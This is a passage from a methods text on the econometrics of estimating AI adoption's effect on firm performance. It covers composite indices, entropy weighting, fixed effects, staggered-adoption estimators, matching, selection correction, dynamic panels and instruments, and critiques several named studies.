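Any single measure can mislead, so some researchers combine several into a composite performance index. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) covers the method in detail for indices that compare countries, and the steps are the same for firms.

Researchers start by putting the indicators on a common scale, because a patent count and a percentage can't sensibly be added. Standardising an indicator means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Min-max scaling sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, so one extreme value can leave all the other firms in a narrow band. Researchers also need to reverse indicators for which lower is better, such as costs.

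The analyst then weights the indicators. Experts can compare them in pairs or divide a fixed number of points among them. Principal components analysis instead finds the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation the indicators share, so it gives little weight to an indicator that moves independently of the rest, however important it is. The weights also depend on how the analyst extracts the common factors. In the Handbook's running example, a United Nations index of countries' technology, university enrolment has a weight of 0.16 under one extraction method and 0.02 under another. The entropy method, common in Chinese studies, sets the weights from the spread of each indicator across firms.

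None of these weighting methods is a gold standard, as *Maximum Entropy-Minimum Residual Model* (2025) notes, and some can give all the weight to one indicator. The OECD concludes that weights "are essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them.

The last step is usually to multiply and add:

$$I_{it} = \sum_j w_j z_{jit} \qquad (8)$$

Here $z_{jit}$ is the scaled value of indicator $j$ for firm $i$ in year $t$, and $w_j$ is its weight. Because the index is a weighted sum, a good result on one indicator can offset a bad one on another, so a rise in patents can hide a fall in profit.

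The weights in equation (8) also differ from the indicators' influence on the index. An index might give standardised return on assets, return on equity and patents a weight of one third each. If the two returns have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with patents, they account for about 79 per cent of the variance of the index, and patents for 21 per cent. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) measured this discrepancy in well-known indices and found it large in the 2009 version of the Human Development Index (0.63) but almost absent in the 2010 version (0.02). *Purely analytic composites* (2026) proposes an algebraic way to make the influence of standardised indicators match the intended weights.

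### Entropy weights for four firms

The entropy method first turns each indicator into shares. Let $p_{ij}$ be firm $i$'s share of the total of indicator $j$ across $n$ firms. Then

$$e_j = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}, \qquad w_j = \frac{1-e_j}{\sum_k (1-e_k)} \qquad (9)$$

The entropy $e_j$ is 1 when every firm has the same share of the indicator's total and 0 when one firm has all of it. An indicator's weight depends on how far its entropy falls below 1.

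| | Patents | Patent share | Profit margin | Margin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 7 | 0.70 | 14% | 0.28 |
| Firm B | 1 | 0.10 | 12% | 0.24 |
| Firm C | 1 | 0.10 | 13% | 0.26 |
| Firm D | 1 | 0.10 | 11% | 0.22 |
| Entropy | | 0.678 | | 0.997 |
| One minus entropy | | 0.322 | | 0.003 |
| Weight | | 99.1% | | 0.9% |

An index with these weights is almost entirely a patent count. Patents dominate it only because one firm has most of them. The calculation does not measure whether patents matter more than profit to the firm, its owners or its customers. Zhu, Tian and Yan argue in *Effectiveness of Entropy Weight Method in Decision-Making* that entropy weights measure dispersion and cannot correctly reflect importance, and that an indicator with many zeros can get too much weight.

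The result also depends on the scaling. If a researcher applies min-max scaling to the four firms' figures before calculating the shares, the weight on patents falls from 99 to 79 per cent.

### When a composite helps

A composite can be more precise than its parts. Suppose four indicators each equal a firm's true performance plus a random error with the same variance as true performance. Each indicator has a reliability of 0.5, but if the errors are independent, the average of the four has a reliability of 0.8. Random error in the outcome increases the coefficient's standard error but, unlike random error in the AI score, does not shrink the coefficient. A less noisy outcome therefore makes a small effect easier to detect.

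The argument for averaging indicators requires that they measure the same thing and have unrelated errors. Return on assets, return on equity and profit margin all use the same profit figure, so a one-off gain raises all three, and averaging them doesn't remove its effect. Patents and margins have more independent errors, but they hardly measure the same thing.

A better reason to combine performance measures is that AI might improve a firm's products, speed and costs by a little each, and a study of margins alone would miss some of that. A composite can show whether the firm did better on balance, if readers accept that its weights reasonably reflect what matters.

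### Overlap between the index and the other variables

A composite can also produce an association by arithmetic. Suppose a performance index gives a weight of 0.2 to digital investment and 0.8 to profitability, and a researcher uses the same digital investment figure as the AI score. If $\beta_P$ is the coefficient from a regression of profitability on that score, the coefficient for the index is

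$$\beta_I = 0.2 + 0.8\,\beta_P \qquad (10)$$

If digital investment has no association with profitability, the coefficient for the index is still 0.2. If $\beta_P$ is −0.2, the coefficient for the index is still positive, at 0.04, and the study would report a benefit even though profitability had fallen.

The same problem arises when a mediator, such as patents, is also part of the performance index. Then $b$ in equation (3), the association between the mediator and performance, is partly an association of patents with themselves. Overlap can also arise when the index is the explanatory variable and contains components of the outcome. The OECD gives the example of sustainability indices that include gross domestic product (GDP), and advises removing GDP from such an index before correlating it with GDP.

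### An AI index with no record of AI use

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Driven Evaluation Framework for Quantifying the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the journal *Processes* in April 2026, put a composite on the AI side of the regression. Their "Process Performance Index" stands for a firm's "AI-enabled operational capability". They calculated it for 3,515 Chinese listed firms from 2014 to 2022, a total of 20,076 firm-years, from fourteen indicators:

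| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Intelligent investment | Research spending, research staff, digital intangible assets, government subsidies |
| Operational and institutional environment | Operating expenses, asset turnover, inventory, customer concentration, supplier concentration, independent directors, largest shareholder's stake |
| Process output | Invention patent applications, gross profit margin, revenue growth |

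None of the fourteen indicators directly measures whether a firm uses AI. The closest is digital intangible assets, but these include all kinds of software and data, and the patents aren't limited to AI either. A well-run manufacturer with a large laboratory and rising sales could therefore score highly without using any AI.

Lu and colleagues regress return on equity on this index, with firm and year effects and controls. The coefficient is 1.624, with a standard error of 0.060. By their calculation, a one-standard-deviation rise in the index is associated with a 3.41 percentage point higher return on equity. They interpret this as evidence that AI-enabled capability creates value.

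Much of that association may be arithmetic. Return on equity is the product of three ratios, a breakdown known as the DuPont formula, which Lu and colleagues use themselves:

$$\frac{\text{profit}}{\text{equity}} = \frac{\text{profit}}{\text{revenue}} \times \frac{\text{revenue}}{\text{assets}} \times \frac{\text{assets}}{\text{equity}} \qquad (11)$$

The middle ratio, asset turnover, is one of the fourteen indicators, and so are gross margin and operating expenses, which largely determine profit over revenue. The regression controls for debt, and so for most of the variation in the last ratio. If a firm raises its prices by 5 per cent and sells the same quantity at the same cost, its gross margin, revenue growth and asset turnover all rise, and so does its return on equity. The improvement would appear in the regression as an effect of AI-enabled capability.

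The study's further tests do not remove this overlap. The coefficient stays positive (1.011) when the outcome is the following year's return on equity, but a firm with high margins this year usually has high margins next year. The instrument is an industry average of the same index, so it contains the same indicators. Lu and colleagues also report values above 0.9 for Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely indicators move together. A high alpha would suggest that the indicators have something in common, but it can't show that the common factor is AI.

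The reported values of the index also don't fit the paper's described method. Each firm-year has degrees of membership in four grades, which sum to 1. The index multiplies these by 4 for "Excellent", 3 for "Good", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Poor", then adds the results, so every score must be between 1 and 4. Because the grade boundaries are the quartiles of each indicator, the average should be somewhere near 2.5. But the reported mean is 0.115, with a minimum of 0.029 and a maximum of 0.363.

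A change of units cannot explain the difference, because dividing every score by the same number would leave the highest at most four times the lowest, and the reported highest is more than twelve times the lowest. The figures look more like an ordinary weighted sum of indicators scaled from 0 to 1, but the paper describes no such step. The paper also gives 2018 to 2022 as the period for the entropy weights, with the same 20,076 firm-years, but five years of data on 3,515 firms could supply at most 17,575.

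These discrepancies make it unclear what one unit of the index means, though they don't prove that the coefficient is wrong. The paper also doesn't report the final weights, which are based half on the judgments of 15 experts and half on entropy. Patent applications enter as a raw count, which is usually very uneven across firms. If patents took nearly all the entropy weight, as in the four-firm example, they would make up about half of the index.

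### Checking a composite result

The most informative check is to run the regression separately for each component. If the weights are fixed and every regression uses the same rows and controls, the composite's coefficient is exactly the weighted sum of the components' coefficients. Suppose a one-unit rise in AI intensity goes with a rise of 0.5 in scaled patents and a fall of 0.1 in scaled margin. The composite's coefficient is then 0.49 with weights of 99 per cent on patents and 1 per cent on margin, 0.20 with equal weights, and −0.04 with weights of 10 and 90 per cent. Readers who have the separate coefficients can apply their own weights and see that the composite's coefficient turns negative when patents get less than a sixth of the weight.

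Running a separate regression for each component increases the risk of a chance finding. With fourteen independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false positive is about 51 per cent. Researchers can limit this risk by naming the main outcome before they see the results and by reporting all the components, not only the significant ones.

Researchers can also vary the weights. The OECD suggests drawing random weights 10,000 times, recalculating the index each time, and reporting the lowest, median and highest correlation with the other variable. The same procedure works for a regression coefficient. If the coefficient keeps the same sign in nearly all the draws, the conclusion does not depend on the authors' choice of weights.

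Random weights do not remove the overlap, because every draw still includes the shared components. Removing it from Lu and colleagues' study would require rebuilding the index without gross margin, asset turnover, operating expenses and revenue growth, then rerunning the regression. A large fall in the predicted effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in the index would suggest that much of the original result came from the overlap. If an association remained, it would be with research, subsidies, patents and governance, and linking it to AI would still require a measure of AI use.

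## The main regression: what firm and year fixed effects remove

The fixed effects that researchers include in equation (1) determine which firms they compare. For example, a sample might contain four firms over two years. One software company starts using AI in year two, and its return on assets rises by 2.5 points. Another uses no AI and gains 2 points because demand for software is strong that year. Two retailers without AI gain 0.5 points each.

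Firm effects reduce each company to its change between the two years, which removes lasting differences between the companies. Year effects then subtract the 1-point average gain of the three companies without AI, leaving an AI coefficient of 1.5. Sector-by-year effects, a separate constant for each sector in each year, limit the comparison to the two software companies, and the coefficient falls to 0.5.

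Firm effects also remove the evidence from any company whose score never changes. In all ten years of Yu and colleagues' data, Alphabet, Nvidia and IBM score 5 and Apple scores 1. These companies help estimate only the year effects, so the regression contains no direct evidence on whether AI improved Nvidia's performance.

Some panels have too few years of data per firm to use firm fixed effects. Shermatov, Robin and Geuna (2026), in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*, found that each additional AI device a firm brings to market is associated with about 5 per cent higher labour productivity. Many of the firms in their panel appear in only one year, so there is no change over time to measure for them. The paper instead uses country, industry and year effects, and relies on instruments to deal with lasting differences between firms.

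### What the fixed effects leave in

A confounder that changes within a firm at the same time as its AI use still biases the coefficient. In a large sample, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \beta + \theta\pi \qquad (12)$$

Here $\theta$ is the confounder's effect on performance, and $\pi$ is how much the confounder rises with one extra unit of AI after accounting for the fixed effects. Suppose that replacing old computer systems raises a firm's return on assets by 2 points. If 40 per cent of firms replace them in the year they adopt AI, and 10 per cent of other firms do so in that year, then $\pi$ is 0.3. The AI coefficient is then $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ points too high, even if the AI has no effect. A change of management can bias the coefficient in the same way.

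Demand shocks can bias the estimate in either direction. Align Technology's AI score rose from 1 in 2021 to 5 in 2024, while patients were cutting back on non-essential dental work. Neither year effects nor sector-by-year effects remove a shock specific to one company.

Firms may also adopt AI because they expect to grow. A company that foresees a rise in orders might buy AI to help handle them, and its performance would improve after adoption whether or not the AI worked. Yu and colleagues' headcount results show signs that adopters were growing. With firm and year effects, technology firms employ about 44 per cent more people when AI is deeply embedded than when they show no current use. Because firm effects remove lasting differences in size, this figure means that these firms' workforces grew as their AI scores rose, not that larger firms adopt more AI, as Yu and colleagues interpret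 it.

### Deep AI adoption in large US companies

Yu and colleagues do not assume that each step on their five-point scale has the same effect. They estimate a separate coefficient for each score, and let it differ between technology firms and others:

$$Y_{it} = \sum_{k=2}^{5} \beta_k\, 1[A_{it}=k] + \sum_{k=2}^{5} \phi_k\, 1[A_{it}=k]\, T_i + \mu_i + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{it} \qquad (13)$$

The term $1[A_{it}=k]$ equals 1 when the firm has score $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $T_i$ equals 1 for technology firms. The difference between level 5 (deeply embedded AI) and level 1 (no current use) is $\beta_5$ for a firm outside technology and $\beta_5+\phi_5$ for a technology firm. The regression has no control variables, so the fixed effects are its only adjustment for confounders.

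| Level 5 against level 1 | No fixed effects | Firm and year | Firm and sector-by-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log Tobin's q, non-technology | 0.478 | −0.232 | −0.133 |
| The same, without Align and Paycom | | −0.133 | −0.027 |
| Profit margin, non-technology (points) | −2.9 | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| Profit margin, technology (points) | 2.9 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

The estimate of 0.478 means that non-technology firms with deeply embedded AI have a Tobin's q about 61 per cent higher than those with none. This advantage disappears when firm effects are added, which suggests that it mostly reflects highly valued firms adopting more AI. The estimate becomes negative, but it is fragile. Switching to sector-by-year effects shrinks it as much as leaving out Align and Paycom does. With both changes it is −0.027, with a standard error of 0.074. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a Tobin's q about 16 per cent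 lower to one 13 per cent higher, so the data are consistent with a sizeable gain, a sizeable loss or no difference.

The profit margin estimate moves the other way, from slightly negative without fixed effects to strongly positive with them. But only 19 companies outside technology are in the top category. When Yu and colleagues plot the average margins, they say this group is too small for a meaningful comparison. The regression with firm effects uses even less information, because it relies only on changes in these companies' scores.

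Moderna alone could account for much of the result. In 2019 it lost $514 million on revenue of $60 million, a margin of −854 per cent, the lowest in the data. Its AI score that year was 3. By 2021, when it was selling its Covid-19 vaccine, its score was 5 and its margin was 66 per cent. Averaged over 19 companies, that 920-point rise is 48 points each, far more than the estimated 12.6. Moderna was losing money again by 2023, still with a score of 5, so its net influence is hard to judge without rerunning the regression. Yu and colleagues do not report margin results without Moderna. The 2019 loss also lowers the estimate for level 3, which adds to the dip in their J-curve.

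For technology firms, they describe both the 5.0 and the 2.6 as significant, but their table gives no standard error for the sum $\beta_5+\phi_5$. If the estimates for technology and non-technology firms are independent, the table implies standard errors of about 3.2 points for the 5.0 and 4.6 points for the 2.6, so neither estimate would be twice its standard error.

Revenue per employee shows no gain. Outside technology, the level 5 coefficient is −0.001, with a 95 per cent interval from about 7 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, which is too wide to rule out a worthwhile improvement. Revenue per employee is about 4 per cent lower at levels 2 and 3 than at level 1, and these differences are significant. Yu and colleagues suggest that firms with less productive employees may find AI more attractive.

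They treat all these figures as correlations, partly because management quality, culture and reorganisation can change alongside AI use.

### Standard errors that ignore repeated rows

Yu and colleagues do not mention clustering their standard errors by firm. In their columns without fixed effects, the standard errors match the textbook formula for independent rows almost exactly, so those in the columns with fixed effects are probably unclustered too.

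Firm effects remove a firm's average error over the whole panel but not the correlation between its errors from year to year, so the textbook standard error can still be too small. Suppose half the firms in a ten-year panel adopt AI midway, and each firm's errors have a correlation of 0.7 from one year to the next, 0.49 over two years, and so on. The true standard error is then about 1.75 times the textbook one.

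Applying that factor to Yu and colleagues' results would put the 12.6-point margin estimate 1.7 standard errors from zero instead of 3.0, and the −0.232 estimate for Tobin's q 1.9 instead of 3.4. Neither would be significant at the 5 per cent level. The right factor for their data could be larger or smaller. Even clustered standard errors tend to be too small when a coefficient depends on as few as 19 firms.

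### Which firms adopt

*Artificial intelligence, complementary assets and productivity* (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2023), the French research that Castellacci cites, directly tests how much of AI users' advantage comes from which firms adopt AI. It matches company accounts to a government survey of about 9,000 firms that asked whether they had used AI in 2018. AI users were more productive than other firms on average, but the difference disappeared when the regression controlled for past productivity, digital technologies, staff computing skills and fast broadband. Most of the advantage therefore appears to reflect productive, digitally advanced firms choosing to use AI.

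Firms that developed their own AI remained more productive with the same controls, and in a model that jointly estimates the decision to adopt AI and productivity. Calvino and Fontanelli read this as a positive effect of AI on these firms. They reached the same conclusions in *AI Users Are Not All Alike* (2024), a working paper whose final version appeared in *Research Policy* in 2026.

The survey recorded AI use in a single year, so the analysis cannot include firm fixed effects. A firm able to build its own AI in 2018 may have had talented engineers or managers that the controls do not capture. The controls could also hide a real effect for firms that bought AI. If one of these firms had started using AI before 2018, its past productivity may already include some of the benefit, and controlling for past productivity would remove that benefit from the estimate.

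Selection may also work differently now that AI is common. More than two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees reported using generative AI at the start of 2026, according to Banque de France's *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (2026). Firms without AI are now a minority, and may make a poor comparison group for reasons that did not apply in 2018.

### Firms that adopt at different times

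Fixed effects can produce a misleading estimate even when there are no confounders. Suppose AI raises a firm's performance by 1 unit in its first year of use and by 4 units in its second, and nothing else affects performance.

| Performance | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter (starts in year 2) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Late adopter (starts in year 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Firm that never adopts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

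With only the two adopters in the data, a regression with firm and year effects gives an AI coefficient of −0.5, the average of two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, the early adopter gains 1 unit and the late adopter gains nothing, a difference of 1. Between years 2 and 3, the late adopter gains 1 unit. The early adopter is now the comparison firm, since its AI use has not changed, but it gains 3 units because the benefit from its AI has grown, so the difference is −2.

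Adding the firm that never adopts raises the coefficient to 1, still half the true average effect of 2 across the three firm-years with AI. Both regressions are wrong because the effect grows over time. If AI added 1 unit in every year of use, both would give 1.

Some estimators avoid using earlier adopters as controls. The Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator groups firms by when they adopted and calculates a separate effect for each group in each later period, comparing the group only with firms that have not adopted. In the example, the effects are 1, 4 and 1, which average 2. The Sun–Abraham estimator also calculates separate effects for each group, then averages them by time since adoption. Both methods require adoption to be yes-or-no and permanent. They also assume parallel trends, meaning that without AI, the adopters' performance would have changed by the same average amount as the comparison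 firms' performance.

### Scores with several levels

Most studies of listed firms use a graded AI score, which needs a stronger assumption. Suppose firm A gains 1 unit of performance per level of AI and adopts one level, while firm B gains 3 units per level and adopts two. A third firm uses no AI, and its performance does not change. Compared with the third firm, A has gained 1 unit and B has gained 6. The second level therefore seems to be worth 5 units, although it would be worth only 1 to A and was worth 3 to B. The 2 units beyond B's 3 arise because B also gained 2 more than A from the first level.

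The parallel trends assumption is enough to compare each firm with a non-user. Comparing different levels of use requires what Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna call strong parallel trends. Roughly, firms at different levels of use would have to gain equally from the same amount of AI. This is doubtful if firms choose how much AI to use based on how much they expect to gain. Yu and colleagues suggest this kind of selection as one possible reason for the large margin estimate outside technology. Their use of a separate coefficient for each score does not remove the problem.

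Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna provide estimators for treatments that vary in amount. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille developed one for treatments that can rise and fall. It compares firms whose score has changed with firms that started at the same score and have not changed yet. In Yu and colleagues' data, Boeing's score rose from 1 in 2017 to 3 in 2019 and was back at 1 in 2020. Such a reversal may be an error in the score, which the estimator cannot correct.

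### A panel of earnings calls

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, treated adoption as a yes-or-no event instead of a graded score. They used transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts, for 13,331 listed firms in more than 90 countries from 2010 to 2025. An OpenAI model classified whether sentences that mentioned AI described actual use. They matched each adopter to a never-adopting firm that was similar in characteristics such as size, growth and profitability, and clustered standard errors by firm.

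They presented one version in a March 2026 paper and another in slides that June. The outcomes are annual growth rates, and the estimates come from the ordinary regression with firm and quarter fixed effects.

| | March paper | June slides |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption begins with | First call that describes AI use | Two quarters in a row |
| Matched pairs | 1,333 | 1,296 |
| Employment growth (points) | −1.1 | −1.4 |
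| Revenue growth (points) | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| Growth in revenue per employee (points) | 0.9 | −0.6 |

Employment growth is significantly slower in both versions, and this result does not depend on the problem with adoption dates. The Callaway–Sant'Anna estimate in the March paper is −1.3 points, significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the Sun–Abraham estimate in the June slides is −1.0 points.

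Matching makes a bigger difference. Without it, the March estimate for employment growth is only −0.2 points and not significant. Rice and Guerrini say this is because adopters were already growing faster, which hid the negative effect. But firm fixed effects remove any constant lead in growth, so this explanation works only if the lead would have widened without AI. Fast growth often fades, and if adopters' growth was fading, the unmatched estimate would be too negative.

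The revenue result is much less stable, with no change in the March paper and a significant fall of 2 points in the June one. The likely cause is the different choice of firms and matches, because the stricter definition of adoption cannot explain the gap. Under that definition, the two-quarter rule, the March paper reports −1.9 points for employment growth and 1.6 for growth in revenue per employee, which add up to revenue growth of about −0.3.

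Rice and Guerrini also split the June results at the release of ChatGPT. Growth in revenue per employee is 1.4 points lower among adopters before that date and 1.6 points higher after it, but the later figure is significant only at the 10 per cent level. They suggest that generative AI is beginning to replace labour. They also warn that interest rates were rising and the technology sector was in a correction at the time, and quarter effects remove only the part of these shocks that all firms shared.

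Researchers check parallel trends by testing whether adopters and their matches were already diverging before adoption. In the March paper, the matched firms fail this test for employment growth ($p = 0.022$). The gap between adopters and their matches averaged 0.6 points higher over the quarters before adoption than in the last of those quarters, which suggests that adopters were already slowing down. Rice and Guerrini attribute the failure to noise in one quarter.

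The June sample passes the test ($p = 0.475$), using five pre-adoption estimates instead of seven. But the test could easily miss a gradual slowdown. Suppose adopters' employment growth was falling relative to their matches' by 0.1 points each quarter for reasons unrelated to AI. Six quarters before adoption, the gap would be only 0.5 points above its level in the last quarter before adoption, and the standard error of that estimate is 0.3. If the slowdown continued, it would lower adopters' relative growth by an average of 0.7 points after adoption, about three-quarters of the Sun–Abraham estimate.

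## Attempts to remove the remaining bias

Most studies of listed firms follow the main regression with "endogeneity tests". AI use is endogenous when it is correlated with the error term $\varepsilon_{it}$, which can result from a confounder, reverse causation or errors in the AI score. Despite their name, most of these tests produce a new estimate rather than detect endogeneity, and that estimate is unbiased only if a further assumption is true.

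### Lagged AI scores

The simplest method regresses this year's performance on last year's AI score, on the argument that this year's profit cannot have caused last year's AI purchase. This works only if nothing that influenced last year's AI use also affects this year's performance, except through that AI use.

Using last year's AI score does not remove the bias if shocks persist from one year to the next. Suppose AI has no effect, a firm's performance equals demand for its products, and its AI score equals that demand plus a random error with the same variance. The coefficient on the same year's score is 0.5. If demand has a correlation of 0.7 from one year to the next, the coefficient on last year's score is still 0.35, which would be highly statistically significant in a large panel.

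A lag can even add bias when firms adopt AI because they expect to grow. Suppose a firm wins a large contract in 2023 for delivery in 2024, and buys AI in 2023 to prepare. The contract raises its return on assets by 2 percentage points in 2024. Comparing 2023 AI use with 2023 returns shows no gain, but comparing it with 2024 returns makes the whole increase look like an effect of AI. Yu and colleagues use Tobin's q as a proxy for expected growth and find that technology firms with a higher q use more AI. This could be because firms buy AI when they expect to grow, or because investors value firms more highly for using AI.

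Researchers can check for remaining bias by adding next year's AI score to the regression. AI that a firm has not yet bought can rarely improve this year's performance, so a positive coefficient on that score suggests that good results lead to AI purchases or that something else drives both. The check would not detect the bias in the contract example, because the firm's returns rise only after it buys the AI.

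### Matching on observed traits

In matching, researchers pair each adopter with a similar non-adopter and compare the two. They often estimate each firm's probability of adopting AI from traits such as size, debt and age, then pair firms with similar probabilities. This avoids comparing giant adopters with tiny non-adopters. But matching on these traits is no better than controlling for them at removing the influence of an unobserved confounder, such as a new chief executive. Both methods require that no such confounder remains.

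Matching on past performance can also create a bias. Suppose adopters normally earn 8 per cent on their assets and non-adopters 4 per cent, and half of any departure from normal disappears within a year. A researcher pairs an adopter and a non-adopter that both earned 7 per cent this year. The adopter has had a slightly poor year and should recover to 7.5 per cent, while the non-adopter has had a very good one and should fall back to 5.5 per cent. The adopter should therefore earn 2 points more next year even if AI has no effect.

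Many studies include a table of average traits after matching. In this example, the table would show a perfect match on this year's return, and the warning sign would be a gap in earlier years' returns. Another warning sign is an estimate that changes with the choice of pairs, as Rice and Guerrini's estimate for revenue growth probably does.

### Heckman selection correction

The economist James Heckman devised this correction for outcomes that researchers observe only for some firms. Shermatov and colleagues have this problem in their medical-device study. Their analysis of which firms introduce AI devices covers 4,094 firms, but their productivity regressions cover only 433, because the company database has many gaps. They acknowledge that firms with usable accounts may differ from the rest.

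The correction first fits a probit model, which turns a weighted sum of a firm's traits, $s_i$, into the probability that the firm is in the sample. It then adds the inverse Mills ratio, $\phi(s_i)/\Phi(s_i)$, to the performance equation, where $\phi$ is the height of the normal curve at $s_i$ and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. If the unobserved influences on selection and performance follow a joint normal distribution, the ratio is proportional to the average error among the selected firms, so including it removes the bias.

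Studies of listed firms usually have accounts for every firm, so they apply the method to the decision to adopt AI instead. The correction term is the ratio above for adopters and $-\phi(s_i)/(1-\Phi(s_i))$ for non-adopters.

In practice, both versions need a variable that affects selection but has no direct effect on performance. Without one, the ratio depends only on traits already in the equation, and only its slight curvature separates its effect from theirs. As $s_i$ rises from −1 to −0.5 to 0, the ratio falls from 1.53 to 1.14 to 0.80, whereas a straight line would give 1.16 in the middle. A first step with no additional variable is therefore a clear reason to doubt the correction. The near-linearity also makes the coefficient on the ratio imprecise, so an insignificant coefficient doesn't show that selection is harmless.

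### Dynamic panel estimators

Firms that did well last year may both do well this year and buy more AI. Dynamic panel estimators allow for this by adding last year's performance to the equation:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha Y_{i,t-1} + \beta A_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \mu_i + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{it} \qquad (14)$$

Ordinary firm fixed effects now bias the estimate of $\alpha$, because subtracting a firm's average mixes the errors of all years into each year's figures and so makes last year's performance correlated with the error. If the true $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the panel has ten usable years, the fixed-effects estimate is about 0.34. The estimate of $\beta$ can also be wrong.

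The Arellano–Bond estimator instead uses changes from one year to the next, which removes $\mu_i$. Its instruments for those changes are the firm's figures from two or more years earlier. It is a form of the generalised method of moments (GMM), which chooses the coefficients that make the instruments and the errors as close to uncorrelated as possible. It also assumes that a firm's errors are unrelated from year to year once the equation includes last year's performance. A reorganisation that raises both AI use and profit over three years would violate this assumption. A popular extension, system GMM, also requires that changes in AI use be unrelated to firms' permanent advantages, which is doubtful if well-run firms are increasing their AI use faster.

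Researchers should report a test usually labelled AR(2), in which a low p-value means that figures from two years earlier are not valid instruments. They should also report how many instruments they used. In a ten-year panel, one variable can supply 36 instruments, and three can supply 108. With so many, the Hansen test tends to miss invalid instruments, so a p-value close to 1 is a warning sign.

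Old figures can also be poor predictors of current changes. If firms' AI use has a correlation of 0.9 from one year to the next and 0.81 over two years, the level of use two years ago accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in this year's change.

### Instruments

An instrument from outside the firm can avoid some of these problems. Suppose some regions subsidise AI training for reasons unrelated to local firms' prospects. Firms there have AI scores 0.5 units higher than firms elsewhere, and returns on assets 0.2 points higher. If the subsidy affects returns only through AI use, one unit of AI adds 0.4 points:

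$$\hat\beta_{IV} = \frac{\text{effect of the instrument on performance}}{\text{effect of the instrument on AI use}} \qquad (15)$$

Researchers usually calculate the instrumental-variable estimate by two-stage least squares. The first stage predicts AI use from the instrument and the controls, and the second regresses performance on predicted AI use.

Call the instrument's effect on AI use $\pi$, and let $\delta$ be its direct effect on performance, meaning any effect that does not run through the firm's own AI use. The instrument's total effect on performance is then $\beta\pi + \delta$, and dividing by $\pi$ gives

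$$\hat\beta_{IV} = \beta + \frac{\delta}{\pi} \qquad (16)$$

The estimate is right only if $\delta$ is zero. When $\pi$ is small, even a slight direct effect becomes a large error.

### The industry average as an instrument

A common instrument is the average AI score of the other firms in the industry. The rationale is that firms copy their peers' adoption, while the peers' AI does not otherwise affect the firm's profit. But firms in one industry share customers, suppliers and regulations. Strong demand can raise AI spending and profits throughout an industry, which makes $\delta$ positive. Rivals can also use AI to take a firm's customers, which makes $\delta$ negative.

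*A Data-Driven Evaluation Framework for Quantifying the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, by Lu and colleagues in *Processes*, uses the other firms' average on its composite index, rather than on an AI score, as its instrument. The first-stage coefficient is 0.796 and the second-stage estimate is 1.751, so the instrument's total association with return on equity is 0.796 × 1.751, or 1.394. Any part of that association that comes directly from industry conditions is divided by 0.796 and included in the estimate.

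| Direct effect ($\delta$) | Amount it adds to the estimate | Effect left for the firm's own index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.751 |
| 0.5 | 0.628 | 1.123 |
| 1.0 | 1.256 | 0.495 |
| 1.394 | 1.751 | 0 |

In the last row, a firm's return on equity would have to rise by about 1.4 points for every 0.01 rise in the industry average, for reasons the firm's own index does not capture. An effect that large may be implausible. But the standard error is 0.869, so the estimate is barely significant, and a direct effect of 0.04 points per 0.01 rise in the industry average would make it insignificant.

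Lu and colleagues point to a first-stage F statistic of 78.1, well above the usual thresholds. The industry average therefore predicts a firm's index well enough to avoid the problems caused by a very small $\pi$. But the F statistic provides no evidence about $\delta$, because its calculation doesn't use return on equity. If they replaced return on equity with rainfall at each firm's headquarters and used the same rows, the F statistic would still be 78.1. A boom that raises margins throughout an industry, and so affects profits directly, can even increase the F statistic by making firms' indices move together.

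Adding industry-by-year effects would control for such booms, but would also remove the useful part of the instrument. Within one industry and year, the average index of the other firms differs between firms only because each average leaves out the firm's own index. The instrument then becomes a rescaled copy of the firm's own index with the sign reversed. If all the industry groups were the same size, the instrumented estimate would equal the ordinary regression's estimate.

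Lu and colleagues suggest that measurement error may have made the ordinary estimate of 1.624 too low, since the instrumented estimate is 0.127 higher. That gap is only about a seventh of the instrumented estimate's standard error, so it is not evidence of such a bias.

### Three instruments with a better rationale

In the best-known study in this field, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) use the supply of AI-trained graduates to address this bias. Firms tend to recruit from the same universities year after year, so when demand for AI specialists rose, firms that already hired from universities strong in AI research could recruit them more easily. The researchers find that US listed firms that invest more in AI grow faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly by developing new products, and that larger firms benefit most.

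The strongest objection is that universities strong in AI also produce excellent software engineers and managers, so the firms that recruit there might have grown faster anyway. One reply is that the recruiting ties predate the AI boom, and that researchers can control for ties to universities strong in computer science generally. That leaves only advantages specific to the AI-strong universities as a source of this bias. The estimate mostly concerns firms whose AI use depends on hiring specialists, and may not apply to firms that buy ready-made AI.

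*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) uses a European Investment Bank survey that covers about 12,000 EU firms and 800 US firms a year. The paper matches each EU firm to US firms of the same sector and size with similar innovation, investment, management practices and external finance. The share of those US firms that use AI is the instrument for the EU firm's own adoption. The paper estimates that AI adoption raises labour productivity by 4 per cent, with no loss of employment in the short run. Medium and large firms gain most.

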